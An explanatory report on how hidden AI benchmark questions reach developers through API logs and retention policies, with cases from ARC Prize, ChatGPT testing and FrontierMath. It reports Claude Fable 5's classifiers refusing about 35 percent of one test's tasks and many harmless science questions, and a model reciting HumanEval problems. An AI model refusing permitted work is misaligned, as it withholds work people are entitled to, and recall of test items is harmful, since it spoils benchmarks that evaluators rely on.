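# Do AI developers gain from test questions they can see in customer data? Hidden benchmarks and data-retention rules

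## How outside testing shows hidden questions to the developer

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and governments use the scores to compare competing companies' models. Outside evaluators (universities, nonprofits, government institutes) run many of these tests because a company that grades its own model benefits from a high score.

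*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) divides the content of a benchmark into the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the method for combining the results into one number. The simplest such number is accuracy. In the notation of *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark has inputs x₁ to xₜ (the questions) and labels l₁ to lₜ (the correct answers), and M(w, xᵢ) is the answer to question i from a model with weights w, the numbers that training adjusts. Accuracy is the share of questions for which M(w, xᵢ) equals lᵢ. Only the inputs have to reach the model, so the labels can stay on the evaluator's own computer.

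Accuracy on a test is good evidence of a model's ability only if the model was not trained on the questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close copies in a model's training data. Truong and colleagues recall an early warning sign: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Developers collect much of their training text from the internet, where public benchmarks are posted, so some evaluators now keep a hidden test set of questions they do not publish. NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, recommends this practice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) to lower the risk of contamination.

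### Why the questions have to travel

Hiding questions is easy when the developer publishes the model's weights, because the evaluator can download them and run the test on its own machines. The leading commercial models are closed, meaning their developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get an answer back. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that the API shows an evaluator's prompts to the model's owner in plain text. An evaluator could ask for a copy of the weights, but these are among the most valuable things a developer owns, and Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of frontier weights so that it could keep a benchmark secret.

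School exams have a milder form of this problem. A student who takes the SAT, the American college-entrance test, leaves with a partial memory of a few questions, whereas every API call sends the developer the complete question. Truong and colleagues note that each call is another chance for someone to log the question, store it or accidentally let it into training data.

Test material is exposed once it reaches a place where a developer could read or store it, whether or not anyone does. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests models on abstract puzzles, sorts its tasks by exposure. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, public tasks are free for anyone to use, semi-private tasks go to commercial APIs, and private tasks go to a very small number of trusted parties. The foundation calls the middle set "semi-private" because it accepts that tasks sent to outside servers may leak a little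 over time. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) says the foundation tested OpenAI's o3 only on the semi-private set because it accessed the model through an API. More recently, the foundation declined to run its verified tests of Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the questions, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

Evaluators often want a holdout, a set of questions they keep from the developer so they can compare scores on seen and unseen material. A hidden test set is a holdout until the evaluator first sends it through the developer's API. After that, whether it still counts as one depends on what the developer does with the questions.

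### The path of one question

Suppose a hidden test set includes this question: "A tank holds 240 litres, drains at 8 litres a minute and fills at 3 litres a minute. How long does it take to empty?" The answer in the key is 48 minutes.

The evaluator's harness reads the question from a file. A harness is the software around a model during a test, and it controls the model's memory, tools and number of attempts. Here it adds a line of instructions ("reply with a number only") and sends the whole prompt over an encrypted connection. Encryption protects the text from eavesdroppers in transit, but the receiving side has to decrypt it before the model can process it. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses.

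Evaluators who test a model through a cloud host expose their questions to the host rather than the developer. Many companies rent models this way, and Microsoft states that OpenAI cannot see the prompts that customers send to OpenAI models in Microsoft's cloud.

Programs called safety classifiers then scan prompts and answers for signs of misuse. Microsoft runs its filters while the model is working and says the filters themselves store no text. The tank question will pass, but a question about viruses or software flaws may not, even if its purpose is harmless. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, reported that Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks and flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology". Flags matter for secrecy because staff are most likely to open flagged text.

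The model then answers the question, but answering does not change its weights. Microsoft describes its hosted models as stateless, meaning that no prompt or answer remains in the model. The tank question can influence the weights only if someone stores it, adds it to a training dataset and later trains on that dataset.

Retention, the developer's storage of prompts and outputs after it has answered a request, is therefore the step on which everything else depends. Developers give misuse as the main reason for it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* offers the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through, a pattern that no check of single requests can reveal. The alternative is zero data retention (ZDR), under which the developer stores neither prompts nor outputs once it has answered. OpenAI's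 documentation for API customers, as of November 2026, shows how many separate places a question can rest in, and that ZDR does not empty all of them:

| Where the text can rest | How long | With ZDR |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse-monitoring log | Normally up to 30 days | No prompts or answers in the log |
| Saved responses, on by default in one main API | At least 30 days | Switched off |
| Prompt cache, as encrypted intermediate results | Up to 24 hours | Still possible |
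| Batch jobs, uploaded files and hosted evaluations | Until deleted | Still possible |

Evaluators could easily overlook the bottom row. Someone with thousands of questions may well submit them as one batch job, which ZDR does not cover. ZDR also has a narrow exception for images. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the company keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

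While the text is in a log, automated systems may review it, and in some cases people may too. Microsoft's reviewers can open prompts only if its monitoring system has flagged them or they belong to a suspicious pattern. The reviewers look up prompts by request number, from secured workstations, with a manager's temporary approval. Anthropic says that by default none of its personnel can read the conversations it retains under its 30-day rule, but that a small set of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled path, and that a tamper-proof record logs every access. These are the companies' own accounts. A Microsoft customer who has turned logging off can check that a setting called "ContentLogging" reads "false". Most evaluators can't check even this much, but the setting only confirms how the account is configured.

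The developer's systems delete the log automatically at the end of the retention period. Anthropic makes exceptions for flagged content and material it must keep by law, so a hidden question about a dangerous virus could be kept much longer than the tank question. Deleting the log also doesn't remove copies that an employee or automated process has already put in another dataset. A model with web search may also send parts of a question outside the company in a search query, which is why the ARC Prize Foundation keeps search switched off.

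### What a log contains

The log entry for the tank question would contain the question, the evaluator's instructions, the model's answer and some data about the request, such as the classifiers' results. The correct answer, 48, would appear only if the model gave it, and nothing would mark it as correct, because the answer key never left the evaluator's machine.

The missing answer key matters little for this question, since anyone at the company could work out the answer. It is a real obstacle for a research-level mathematics problem, which may take an expert weeks to solve. Even then, the developer can still gain from the question itself. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which training on task text together with instructions, but without the answers, improved a model's performance.

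Testers sometimes send the developer the answers as well as the questions. Balloccu and colleagues found researchers who had pasted correct answers into ChatGPT as worked examples, or who had asked it to grade outputs against a reference answer. The grading requests deserve more attention now that, as NAAIMES observes, language models often do the grading in automated tests. If the grading model belongs to the developer being tested, that developer receives the answer key or marking guide in a separate request.

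Tests in which the model acts over many steps leave logs with more information. After each step, the harness sends back the result, such as a command's output, an error message or the new state of a game. The tasks in ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's current benchmark, are small interactive games. When a model wins one, the logged requests contain a winning sequence of moves, which is close to an answer key.

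Benchmark questions also aren't labelled as such in the logs. The account name may identify the evaluator, particularly if the two sides have negotiated special terms, so a developer that wanted to find the questions probably could. Filtering them out is difficult because, as Balloccu and colleagues point out, evaluators wrap questions in instructions, shorten them or deliberately alter them, so they no longer match any published list. With a hidden set, the developer has no list to check against. A company that trains on customer prompts could therefore train on test questions unintentionally.

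### Storing, reading, training and choosing

*GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for AI agents that operate computer screens, has a rule for its hidden questions that separates keeping prompts from training on them, which public argument about retention tends to treat as one accusation. Whoever runs the model must agree to use the questions only for the requested evaluation, to keep nothing beyond the brief logs that operation requires, and not to use them for training, data mining or manual inspection. A developer can break any one of these promises while keeping the others. It can store a prompt that no employee ever reads, or train on prompts that no employee has read, because software assembles training data in bulk. An employee can also read a hidden question and learn what the test is like without copying any of it.

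A developer can also use the questions to choose which model to release. It usually has several candidate versions, and it could run stored questions on all of them and pick the one that does best. This adds no questions to the training data, so a search of that data for contamination would find nothing, and it would not breach a contract that forbids only "training".

Publishing only the best score from several versions of a model tends to inflate the result, even when the versions are equally good. If 27 versions have identical ability and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Trask and colleagues cite earlier research on a developer that tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote on models' answers, and then published the top scorer. The developer needed no stored prompts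 because the votes supplied the scores. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues more broadly that hiding a benchmark's questions does not reduce developers' incentive to test many versions in private and announce the best result.

Zero data retention, if it works as described, blocks all four uses, because later use needs a stored copy. But according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025), the evaluator has to trust the company not to change its policy and trust every researcher who handles the data to follow that policy without error.

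Evidence that a developer could use stored test questions, or was allowed to, does not show that it misused them. Balloccu and colleagues estimate that 90 research papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI through ChatGPT's web interface. OpenAI's consumer terms allowed it to train on such data, but the researchers did not show that it had. They left out questions sent through the API because OpenAI's terms ruled out training on those.

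### Three ways for a score to rise

If a developer's next model does better on the test containing the tank question, the developer may have trained it on the items. This means training on the test questions themselves or on rewordings of them, such as the same sum about a leaking boat. In extreme cases, the model can recite the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out problems from the public programming benchmark HumanEval that were not in its input, and even reproduced the original's misspelling "examble".

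Training on the format means training on new tasks built to resemble a benchmark, without using its questions. The developer might generate 50,000 fresh puzzles about tanks, taps and drains, each ending in "reply with a number only". *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing" and distinguishes it from leaking test items. The developer usually doesn't need access to hidden questions to do this, because evaluators tend to publish samples. Stored prompts would help only if the hidden questions differed from the samples in a way that someone reading the logs could notice and copy.

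General improvement is a gain that also appears on comparable tasks the developer has never seen or imitated. A model that gets better at reasoning about rates will solve the tank question and also do better on a pharmacist's dosage problems that nobody at the company has looked at. Statisticians at NIST, the US standards institute, call performance across all similar questions "generalized accuracy", to distinguish it from accuracy on the fixed list in one benchmark.

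A single rise in score can mix all three, and a developer might have achieved most of it without customer data. If a company stored the questions and its score then went up, that is little evidence that storage caused the rise. To establish the cause, we would have to compare the released model with the one the developer would have released had it deleted the questions at once, giving both the same test in the same harness. That second model does not exist, so any evidence that permitted storage raised the score has to be indirect.

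## Recorded cases of hidden questions reaching developers

Three cases show what can happen to test questions when outsiders evaluate a commercial model. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation withheld its semi-private puzzles from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In 2023 academic researchers typed millions of benchmark questions into ChatGPT, apparently without meaning to disclose them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems, and the public learned of this only after the benchmark had become well known. Nobody has shown that the developer trained on the questions in any of these cases. The cases differ in how much the developer received and what it had promised.

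### ARC Prize and Claude Fable 5

The ARC Prize Foundation requires a zero data retention agreement from every provider whose model it tests. It also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply, and works with providers to prevent them from accidentally keeping copies of its tasks. Because it expects some leakage, it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year, so that attention moves to new tasks as the old ones become less useful.

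Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and required all users to accept 30 days' storage of their prompts and outputs, which did not fit these rules. The foundation had early access to the model but did not run its semi-private tasks on it. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the foundation said it would post verified results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

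Three days later, Anthropic suspended everyone's access to the model for a reason unrelated to retention. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that the US government had barred non-citizens from using the model after someone found a way around its cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic could not tell citizens from non-citizens.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
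|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 with 30-day storage, and ARC Prize holds back its semi-private tasks |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends the model after the government's directive |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 without a storage requirement, and ARC Prize publishes its semi-private scores |
| By late November | ARC Prize lists scores for Fable 5 |

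The last row seems to conflict with the first. ARC Prize's *Results* page now lists Fable 5 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, its two older puzzle sets. These are very probably semi-private scores, because the same page lists Opus 5 at 97.5 and 90.4 percent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) identifies those figures as semi-private results. So the foundation seems to have sent Fable 5 the hidden tasks after all.

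ARC Prize's results page does not give the date of the test or the terms Anthropic agreed to. The row is dated 9 June, but that is the model's release date, and other rows also carry release dates. In the Hacker News thread *Claude Opus 5*, started by the user alvis, another user noted on 24 July that Fable had no ARC-AGI score on Anthropic's release page for Opus 5, and blamed the retention policy. The foundation promises to publish results for a released model within 30 days of finishing a test. If it had published nothing by 24 July, it finished the test after 24 June, and since the model was offline until 1 July, the test took place in July or later. This is only a rough inference, because the comment was about Anthropic's page, not the foundation's.

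The terms are harder to work out. If the foundation kept to its rule, Anthropic must have agreed to zero data retention for this test. It could have made a private exception or offered a different service. *Anthropic's Zero Data Retention Now Includes Storing Data for a Meaningful Period* (The Stochastic Parrot, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic was selling a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as zero retention, in documents that also described storing data. The Stochastic Parrot is a machine-run site and a weak source, and there is no evidence that ARC Prize used this service. Alternatively, the foundation may have relaxed its rule.

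Fable 5 still has no score on ARC-AGI-3, the newest set. This may be unrelated to data retention, since ARC Prize also has no scores on it for Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

The foundation had already sent semi-private tasks through Anthropic's servers in 2025, when it tested Claude Opus 4.5. Its objection in June 2026 was therefore to Anthropic storing the questions, not to Anthropic processing them.

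### The evaluators who went ahead

Several other organisations tested Fable 5 at once. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that ranks models, evaluated it with Anthropic before the release and put it first on its index, a composite of ten tests. Vals AI, which has both public and proprietary tests, also ran its suite. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that all users had to accept the 30-day rule, so Vals AI presumably accepted it for its proprietary questions, though some evaluators withheld theirs.

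An evaluator loses nothing by letting a developer store questions that are already on the internet, so the decision to go ahead was easy for much of this testing. Going ahead was a concession only for the proprietary question sets.

Fable 5's safety classifiers made the concession worse. They refused many questions about biology and cybersecurity, or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and at 55.56 percent when refusals counted as failures. The classifiers ran at Anthropic's end, so Anthropic received even the refused questions. An evaluator running a hidden biology test could have exposed most of the test's questions and learned very little about the model.

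### Benchmark questions typed into ChatGPT

ARC Prize knew what Anthropic would store and could refuse those terms. Many of the researchers who tested ChatGPT in its first year seem not to have considered what OpenAI would store.

Balloccu and colleagues tried to measure how much test data had reached OpenAI in this way. They called the problem indirect contamination. A model that starts out clean can become contaminated later if its owner trains an updated version on conversations in which researchers tested it. They could not inspect OpenAI's internal data, so they systematically reviewed published papers that had evaluated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. For each paper, they identified which benchmarks the researchers had used, how many samples they had sent and how they had accessed the model.

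Under OpenAI's terms, whether it could use test questions to improve its models depended on whether they were sent through ChatGPT's website or the API. It could use text from the website unless the user opted out. From March 2023, it could use text from the API only if the customer opted in.

The 4.7 million samples in their estimate all come from papers that used the permissive route. Rajore and colleagues cite the same total and say these papers made up 42 percent of those reviewed. The exposure averaged nearly 18,000 samples per benchmark, far more than a few pasted examples.

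The figure could be too low or too high as an estimate of what OpenAI received. It leaves out everyone who tested ChatGPT but never published, including companies. It may also include researchers who had opted out of training, since papers don't have to mention that.

The survey is also hard to apply to hidden tests, because many of the benchmarks it covers were already public and OpenAI could have collected them from the web. If a later GPT model had recited one word for word, nobody outside the company could have said whether the text came from a researcher's chat or from the web. Reciting a hidden test would be clearer evidence, since the evaluator's own requests would be one of very few ways for the text to get out.

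Evaluators often consider a model safe to test if its developer finished training it before the benchmark appeared. Rajore and colleagues point out that this check misses later updates to the model, which is how test questions in stored conversations would reach it.

Some researchers exposed fewer questions, perhaps unintentionally, by testing closed models on a small sample of each benchmark and open models on all of it. Balloccu and colleagues call this a bad practice because scores from different sets of questions are not comparable. They also found researchers who had leaked data when they could have avoided it. Many could have used the API instead, although they would still have had to rely on OpenAI to keep to its terms.

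### FrontierMath

In the third case the developer owned the questions, so it did not need to store customer data to get them. FrontierMath is a collection of original mathematics problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Epoch AI, an AI research institute, introduced it in November 2024 and published only a few sample problems. The leading models of the time solved less than 2 percent of the problems.

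On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25 percent on the benchmark. Around the same time, Epoch AI revised its paper to acknowledge OpenAI's support, which earlier versions had not mentioned. Few people noticed until January 2025, when someone complained on the forum LessWrong that some of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know who was paying.

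Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, replied that the institute's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch. He accepted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors. He also said that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and their solutions, which it had verbally agreed not to use in training. Later that month, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the statements and solutions except for a holdout of 50.

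OpenAI had far more than a server log would contain, because it held worked solutions by professional mathematicians in a file it knew to be FrontierMath. It had legitimate uses for them, such as measuring its own progress, and it used the problems to test o3 in-house. Only the promise ruled out training on them as well.

Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at the time that he personally believed the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the result until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. I think he was right to distinguish trusting a developer, which is reasonable, from verifying a score.

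When Epoch AI tested the public release of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 percent, compared with 25 percent in OpenAI's earlier test. The two tests differed too much for the drop to show that OpenAI had trained on the problems. Epoch AI used a newer and larger version of the benchmark, OpenAI may have given the model more computing time and a stronger harness, and the released model was not the one OpenAI had shown in December.

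A better check is to run one model, in one harness, on both the held-out problems and the rest. Even this has limited power with a holdout of 50. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 25 percent on both groups, and the groups are equally hard. The standard error of the difference between its scores on 250 seen and 50 unseen problems is

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 250 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 50) ≈ 0.067,

or nearly 7 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 13 points about one time in twenty. The holdout could therefore expose wholesale memorisation of the other 250 problems, but a gain of five points would usually pass unnoticed. The holdout also wears out a little each time Epoch AI uses it to test a model on OpenAI's servers.

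Epoch AI has since revised the benchmark and divided it into tiers of difficulty, so the counts from 2025 may not describe the present version. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Epoch AI scored Fable 5 at 88 percent on the hardest tier and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 75 percent. A developer can therefore get the highest score without owning the questions. OpenAI may still have benefited from owning them, since GPT-5.5 might have scored lower otherwise.

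The same test sent FrontierMath questions to Anthropic's servers. Unless Epoch AI had negotiated special terms, Anthropic kept those prompts for 30 days, as it would have kept ARC Prize's puzzles. Epoch AI tested the model on its hidden questions in the same month that ARC Prize decided not to.

### Refusing to test on a written promise

ARC Prize's refusal can look like an accusation that Anthropic would break the rules it had published for stored prompts. This objection to the refusal has some force. Anthropic limits who may open stored conversations and logs each access, whereas OpenAI's promise about FrontierMath was verbal and also covered the solutions. A company that broke a published rule would also risk legal claims and embarrassment for what might be a small gain on one benchmark.

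ARC Prize prefers zero data retention, but this also depends on trust. An evaluator who believes a company's promise to delete data has no obvious reason to doubt its promise not to train on data it keeps.

An evaluator cannot check either promise, so the usual objection to the second, that it cannot be checked, applies equally to the first. Rajore and colleagues classify all testing through an API as a case in which the evaluator has to trust the model's owner, whatever the contract's terms.

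A promise to delete prompts and a promise not to misuse stored ones can fail in different ways. Once a company deletes prompts, nobody can misuse them, but prompts stored for 30 days stay safe only as long as every employee and automated process with access follows the rules. A badly labelled dataset would be enough to break the second promise without anyone being dishonest, so refusing to rely on it need not imply that the company is lying.

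Honest companies can make mistakes about their training data. Anthropic first reported in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. It then corrected this to say that it had trained on a reshuffled mixture of the public training and public test tasks. Anthropic broke no rule, since anyone may train on public tasks, and it stated in the same correction that it had not trained on the semi-private set. But outsiders learned of the error only because Anthropic reported it, and they would depend on the company in the same way if a semi-private task ever entered a training run.

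The foundation also had a reason to refuse that did not depend on its opinion of Anthropic. It applies the same requirement to all providers. If it had waived the rule for a company it trusted, it would have had to explain to the next company why it trusted that company less. A nonprofit that tests AI models and accepts donations from AI labs is badly placed to judge which labs are more honest.

The refusal mainly hurt people who wanted to know how good the model was. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published six weeks after the dispute began, still described Fable 5 as the company's most capable model for general access. For at least part of that time, readers who relied on ARC Prize for an independent score had none.

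Refusal also does not protect a benchmark against training on the format. Opus 5 had no storage requirement, yet it nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* includes among the suggested explanations practice on similar puzzles, which Anthropic could have built from the public examples. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that the results were also compatible with broader gains in reasoning.

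How far an evaluator should go to avoid storage depends on how much longer its questions will be useful. On ARC-AGI-1, Fable 5 and several competitors have all reached 98.5 percent, so a leak could add at most 1.5 points to their scores. ARC Prize could have accepted 30 days' storage of those questions at little risk. But in June 2026 no model had reached 8 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and a leaked set of games could have ruined the foundation's newest test within months of its release.

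## What company terms allow developers to do with stored prompts

ARC Prize asks every provider for a special agreement before sending it hidden tasks. Most evaluators have no such agreement. A university group that pays for API access by credit card accepts the same standard terms as any other customer. Those terms determine how long the developer may keep the group's questions, who may read them and what else the developer may do with them.

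Testers get the least protection in consumer apps. Anthropic's consumer terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in terms of use, allow the company to train on conversations unless the user opts out. Even if the user opts out, Anthropic may train on conversations that the user has given feedback on or that were flagged for safety. Anthropic could therefore still have the right to train on part of a hidden virology test that someone typed into the Claude app after opting out. ChatGPT users can also opt out of training, according to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention has never been available on the consumer ChatGPT plans.

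API customers get better terms. Anthropic and OpenAI make no distinction between free and paid API use, but Google does, and it matters a great deal. These were the terms in late 2026:

| API route | Storage for abuse monitoring | Who may read the text | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, covered models | At least 30 days | A few approved reviewers | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic with ZDR | None, but covered models only by special arrangement | No stored text to read | No, unless the customer opts in |
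| OpenAI | Normally up to 30 days | Automated systems, sometimes staff | No, unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI with ZDR | No prompts in the log, apart from flagged images | Staff see only flagged images | No, unless the customer opts in |
| Google Gemini API, free | 55 days | Human reviewers | Yes |
| Google Gemini API, paid | 55 days | Authorised staff, if flagged | No, unless the customer shares data |
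| Google Gemini API, paid, with ZDR | Google strips the text before logging | No stored text to read | No, unless the customer shares data |

Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, the company uses prompts from free accounts to develop its products and machine learning technologies. A tester could therefore give Google a hidden test by running a quick trial before turning on billing. Location may also matter. The 2024 version applied the paid terms even to free use in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which gave testers using free accounts there more protection than those in the United States.

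The 55-day figure comes from Google's *Additional usage policies* and is almost twice the period that caused the argument over Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's June rule differed in that it overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements.

### Anthropic's rule for covered models

Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from what it calls "covered models" for at least 30 days by default. The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 with Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model for approved partners. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, most recently Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 is not on the list, so an evaluator with a zero-retention agreement can still use it under that agreement.

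Anthropic justifies the rule by saying that some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its examples include repeated attempts to get around a refusal, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. Someone using a company's stolen login might also send requests that look ordinary one at a time. The argument is plausible, but the rule poses a particular problem for evaluators because their own traffic can look like misuse. A hidden biology test is a long series of difficult, similar requests about dangerous subjects from a single account.

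Anthropic's documents differ on how long it may keep those requests. The company's help article on the rule gives 30 days, while *Covered Models* gives "at least 30 days". Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to keep and review data from covered models, overriding any promise of zero retention. The contract doesn't specify a retention period, so the period appears only in help articles. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require 30 days' notice before most changes to the contract, but the help articles include no such promise.

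The exceptions to deletion also vary. Both help articles let Anthropic keep text longer when the law requires it. *Covered Models* also exempts text that is "subject to a safety investigation", while the other article exempts anything Anthropic's automated systems have flagged. Software can flag a prompt without anyone opening an investigation, so the second exception is potentially much wider. Anthropic calls such cases rare, but they may be common in a test of virology or software flaws. Anthropic also gives a flag as one example of when its reviewers may open stored text, so there may be other grounds.

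Evaluators can limit the rule's reach by using separate workspaces, which are divisions of a customer's Anthropic account. A workspace that can use a covered model cannot have zero retention, but the customer's other workspaces keep it. A group testing both Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 would therefore need to run them from different workspaces to keep zero retention for the Opus test.

Anthropic's commercial terms state that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services", where Customer Content means both the prompts and the model's answers. The help article on retention contains no promise about training. In September, Anthropic wrote in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it had never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never would. It had made a broader promise when it launched Fable 5, saying it would not use the stored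 data "for any non-safety-related purpose".

Stored questions could raise a score even if Anthropic kept its launch promise. Anthropic also said at launch that the data would help it reduce false positives, the harmless requests that its classifiers wrongly block. Suppose reviewers find a few hundred blocked biology questions in the log, judge them harmless, and adjust the classifier's threshold to allow them. The next version of the model would score higher on the test they came from without knowing any more biology. The gap of almost 38 points between Vals AI's two GPQA Diamond scores for Fable 5 suggests that the gain could be large. Anthropic would have used the questions for a safety purpose, and the higher score would arguably be fairer. But an evaluator comparing the two versions could easily mistake the change for better reasoning.

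### Zero retention for customers who qualify

Anthropic softened the rule after many business customers objected. Eligible customers can now use the Fable models with zero retention while the company introduces a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic offers this option for customers' "own internal business applications" and may change or withdraw it.

A public benchmark is a poor fit for that description. A bank that tests Fable on its own loan documents before buying is clearly running an internal application. ARC Prize or a university runs a test to publish the result, and the questions have no role in its internal business. Anthropic decides who is eligible, so it could interpret the phrase broadly and might well approve a well-known evaluator. An evaluator without a contact at the company has little assurance of approval. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data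 Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June rule still applies to subscribers who are not enterprise customers.

Under EFS, Anthropic's automated systems still analyse a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberweapons or the use of stolen credentials. But the customer can store this data in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, under its own encryption keys. When the software flags something, it alerts the customer's staff, and nobody at Anthropic has to read the text.

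This would protect a hidden test better than having Anthropic store the questions for 30 days, although Anthropic's software would still process every question. The evaluator would have to choose the right options, because customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review each require a separate opt-in. Anthropic doesn't charge for these options, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storage.

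Evaluators may find it harder to get access to EFS than to pay for it. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, mostly in regulated industries, including every American bank that regulators class as globally important. The request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that submitting it does not guarantee access. Anthropic does not seem to have had evaluators in mind, though nothing in the design excludes them.

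On 19 August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, its own system for looking for patterns across requests while preserving zero retention. As with EFS, the text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version that uses OpenAI's storage and keys that only the customer holds. The alerts work differently, since OpenAI receives each alert's category and severity and can act on it, but does not receive the text.

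OpenAI began rolling out a form of zero data retention that keeps some prompts in the customer's own storage on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the consulting firm Convective, which had read OpenAI's technical guide. When a classifier refers a request for review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to that storage, where the customer must leave them for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry but no copy. An evaluator who chooses this option may therefore end up with a second set of its hidden questions in a cloud account, and has to guard that account as carefully as the original file.

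OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw zero retention. Its API documentation describes two alternatives that it can impose on particular customers for particular models after giving written notice. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text encrypted on its own infrastructure and bars staff from reading it unless the law requires them to. Under Safety Retention, it may keep text that its classifiers have flagged and let staff read it. OpenAI can use Safety Retention only where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

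Anthropic stores prompts for its strongest models by default but exempts some customers. OpenAI offers zero retention to customers it approves, though it can still store prompts from some of them. The usual contrast, that OpenAI offers zero retention and Anthropic refuses it, is therefore too simple. OpenAI's arrangement still suits evaluators better, because an approved evaluator keeps zero retention unless it receives a notice of an exception. Evaluators should check for such a notice before testing each new model.

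Google has a similar rule for very few of its own models. On Google Cloud, its service for business customers, Google logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days when customers use "Google Frontier Models". Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* lists only one model in that class, a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. For its other models on the service, Google logs prompts only when its classifiers find something suspicious, and may keep them for up to 90 days. Customers who negotiated a master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, but those who accepted the online terms, as a small evaluator probably did, are not.

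### What "no training" leaves open

Read literally, a ban on training with stored prompts does not prohibit three other uses that could raise a score. An employee could read the stored questions and write similar puzzles to train the next model on. A team could also use the questions to choose between candidate models, or read the wrong answers to decide what kind of training data to buy next.

A second clause in Anthropic's commercial terms treats prompts and answers as the customer's confidential information, which Anthropic may use only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. The contract doesn't mention writing practice puzzles for the next model as a right or an obligation. The clause therefore appears to bar all three uses, although Anthropic's public statements emphasize training. Anthropic may still use information it learns elsewhere or develops independently,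 so building practice puzzles from samples the evaluator has published would break neither clause.

OpenAI promises in its API documentation not to use customers' data "to train or improve OpenAI models" unless they opt in. This is broader than its August statement, which mentions only training. "Improve" plausibly covers writing imitation puzzles and studying wrong answers. It is less clear whether it covers choosing among finished models. The company ends up selling a better model, but a lawyer could argue that the choice improved none of the candidates.

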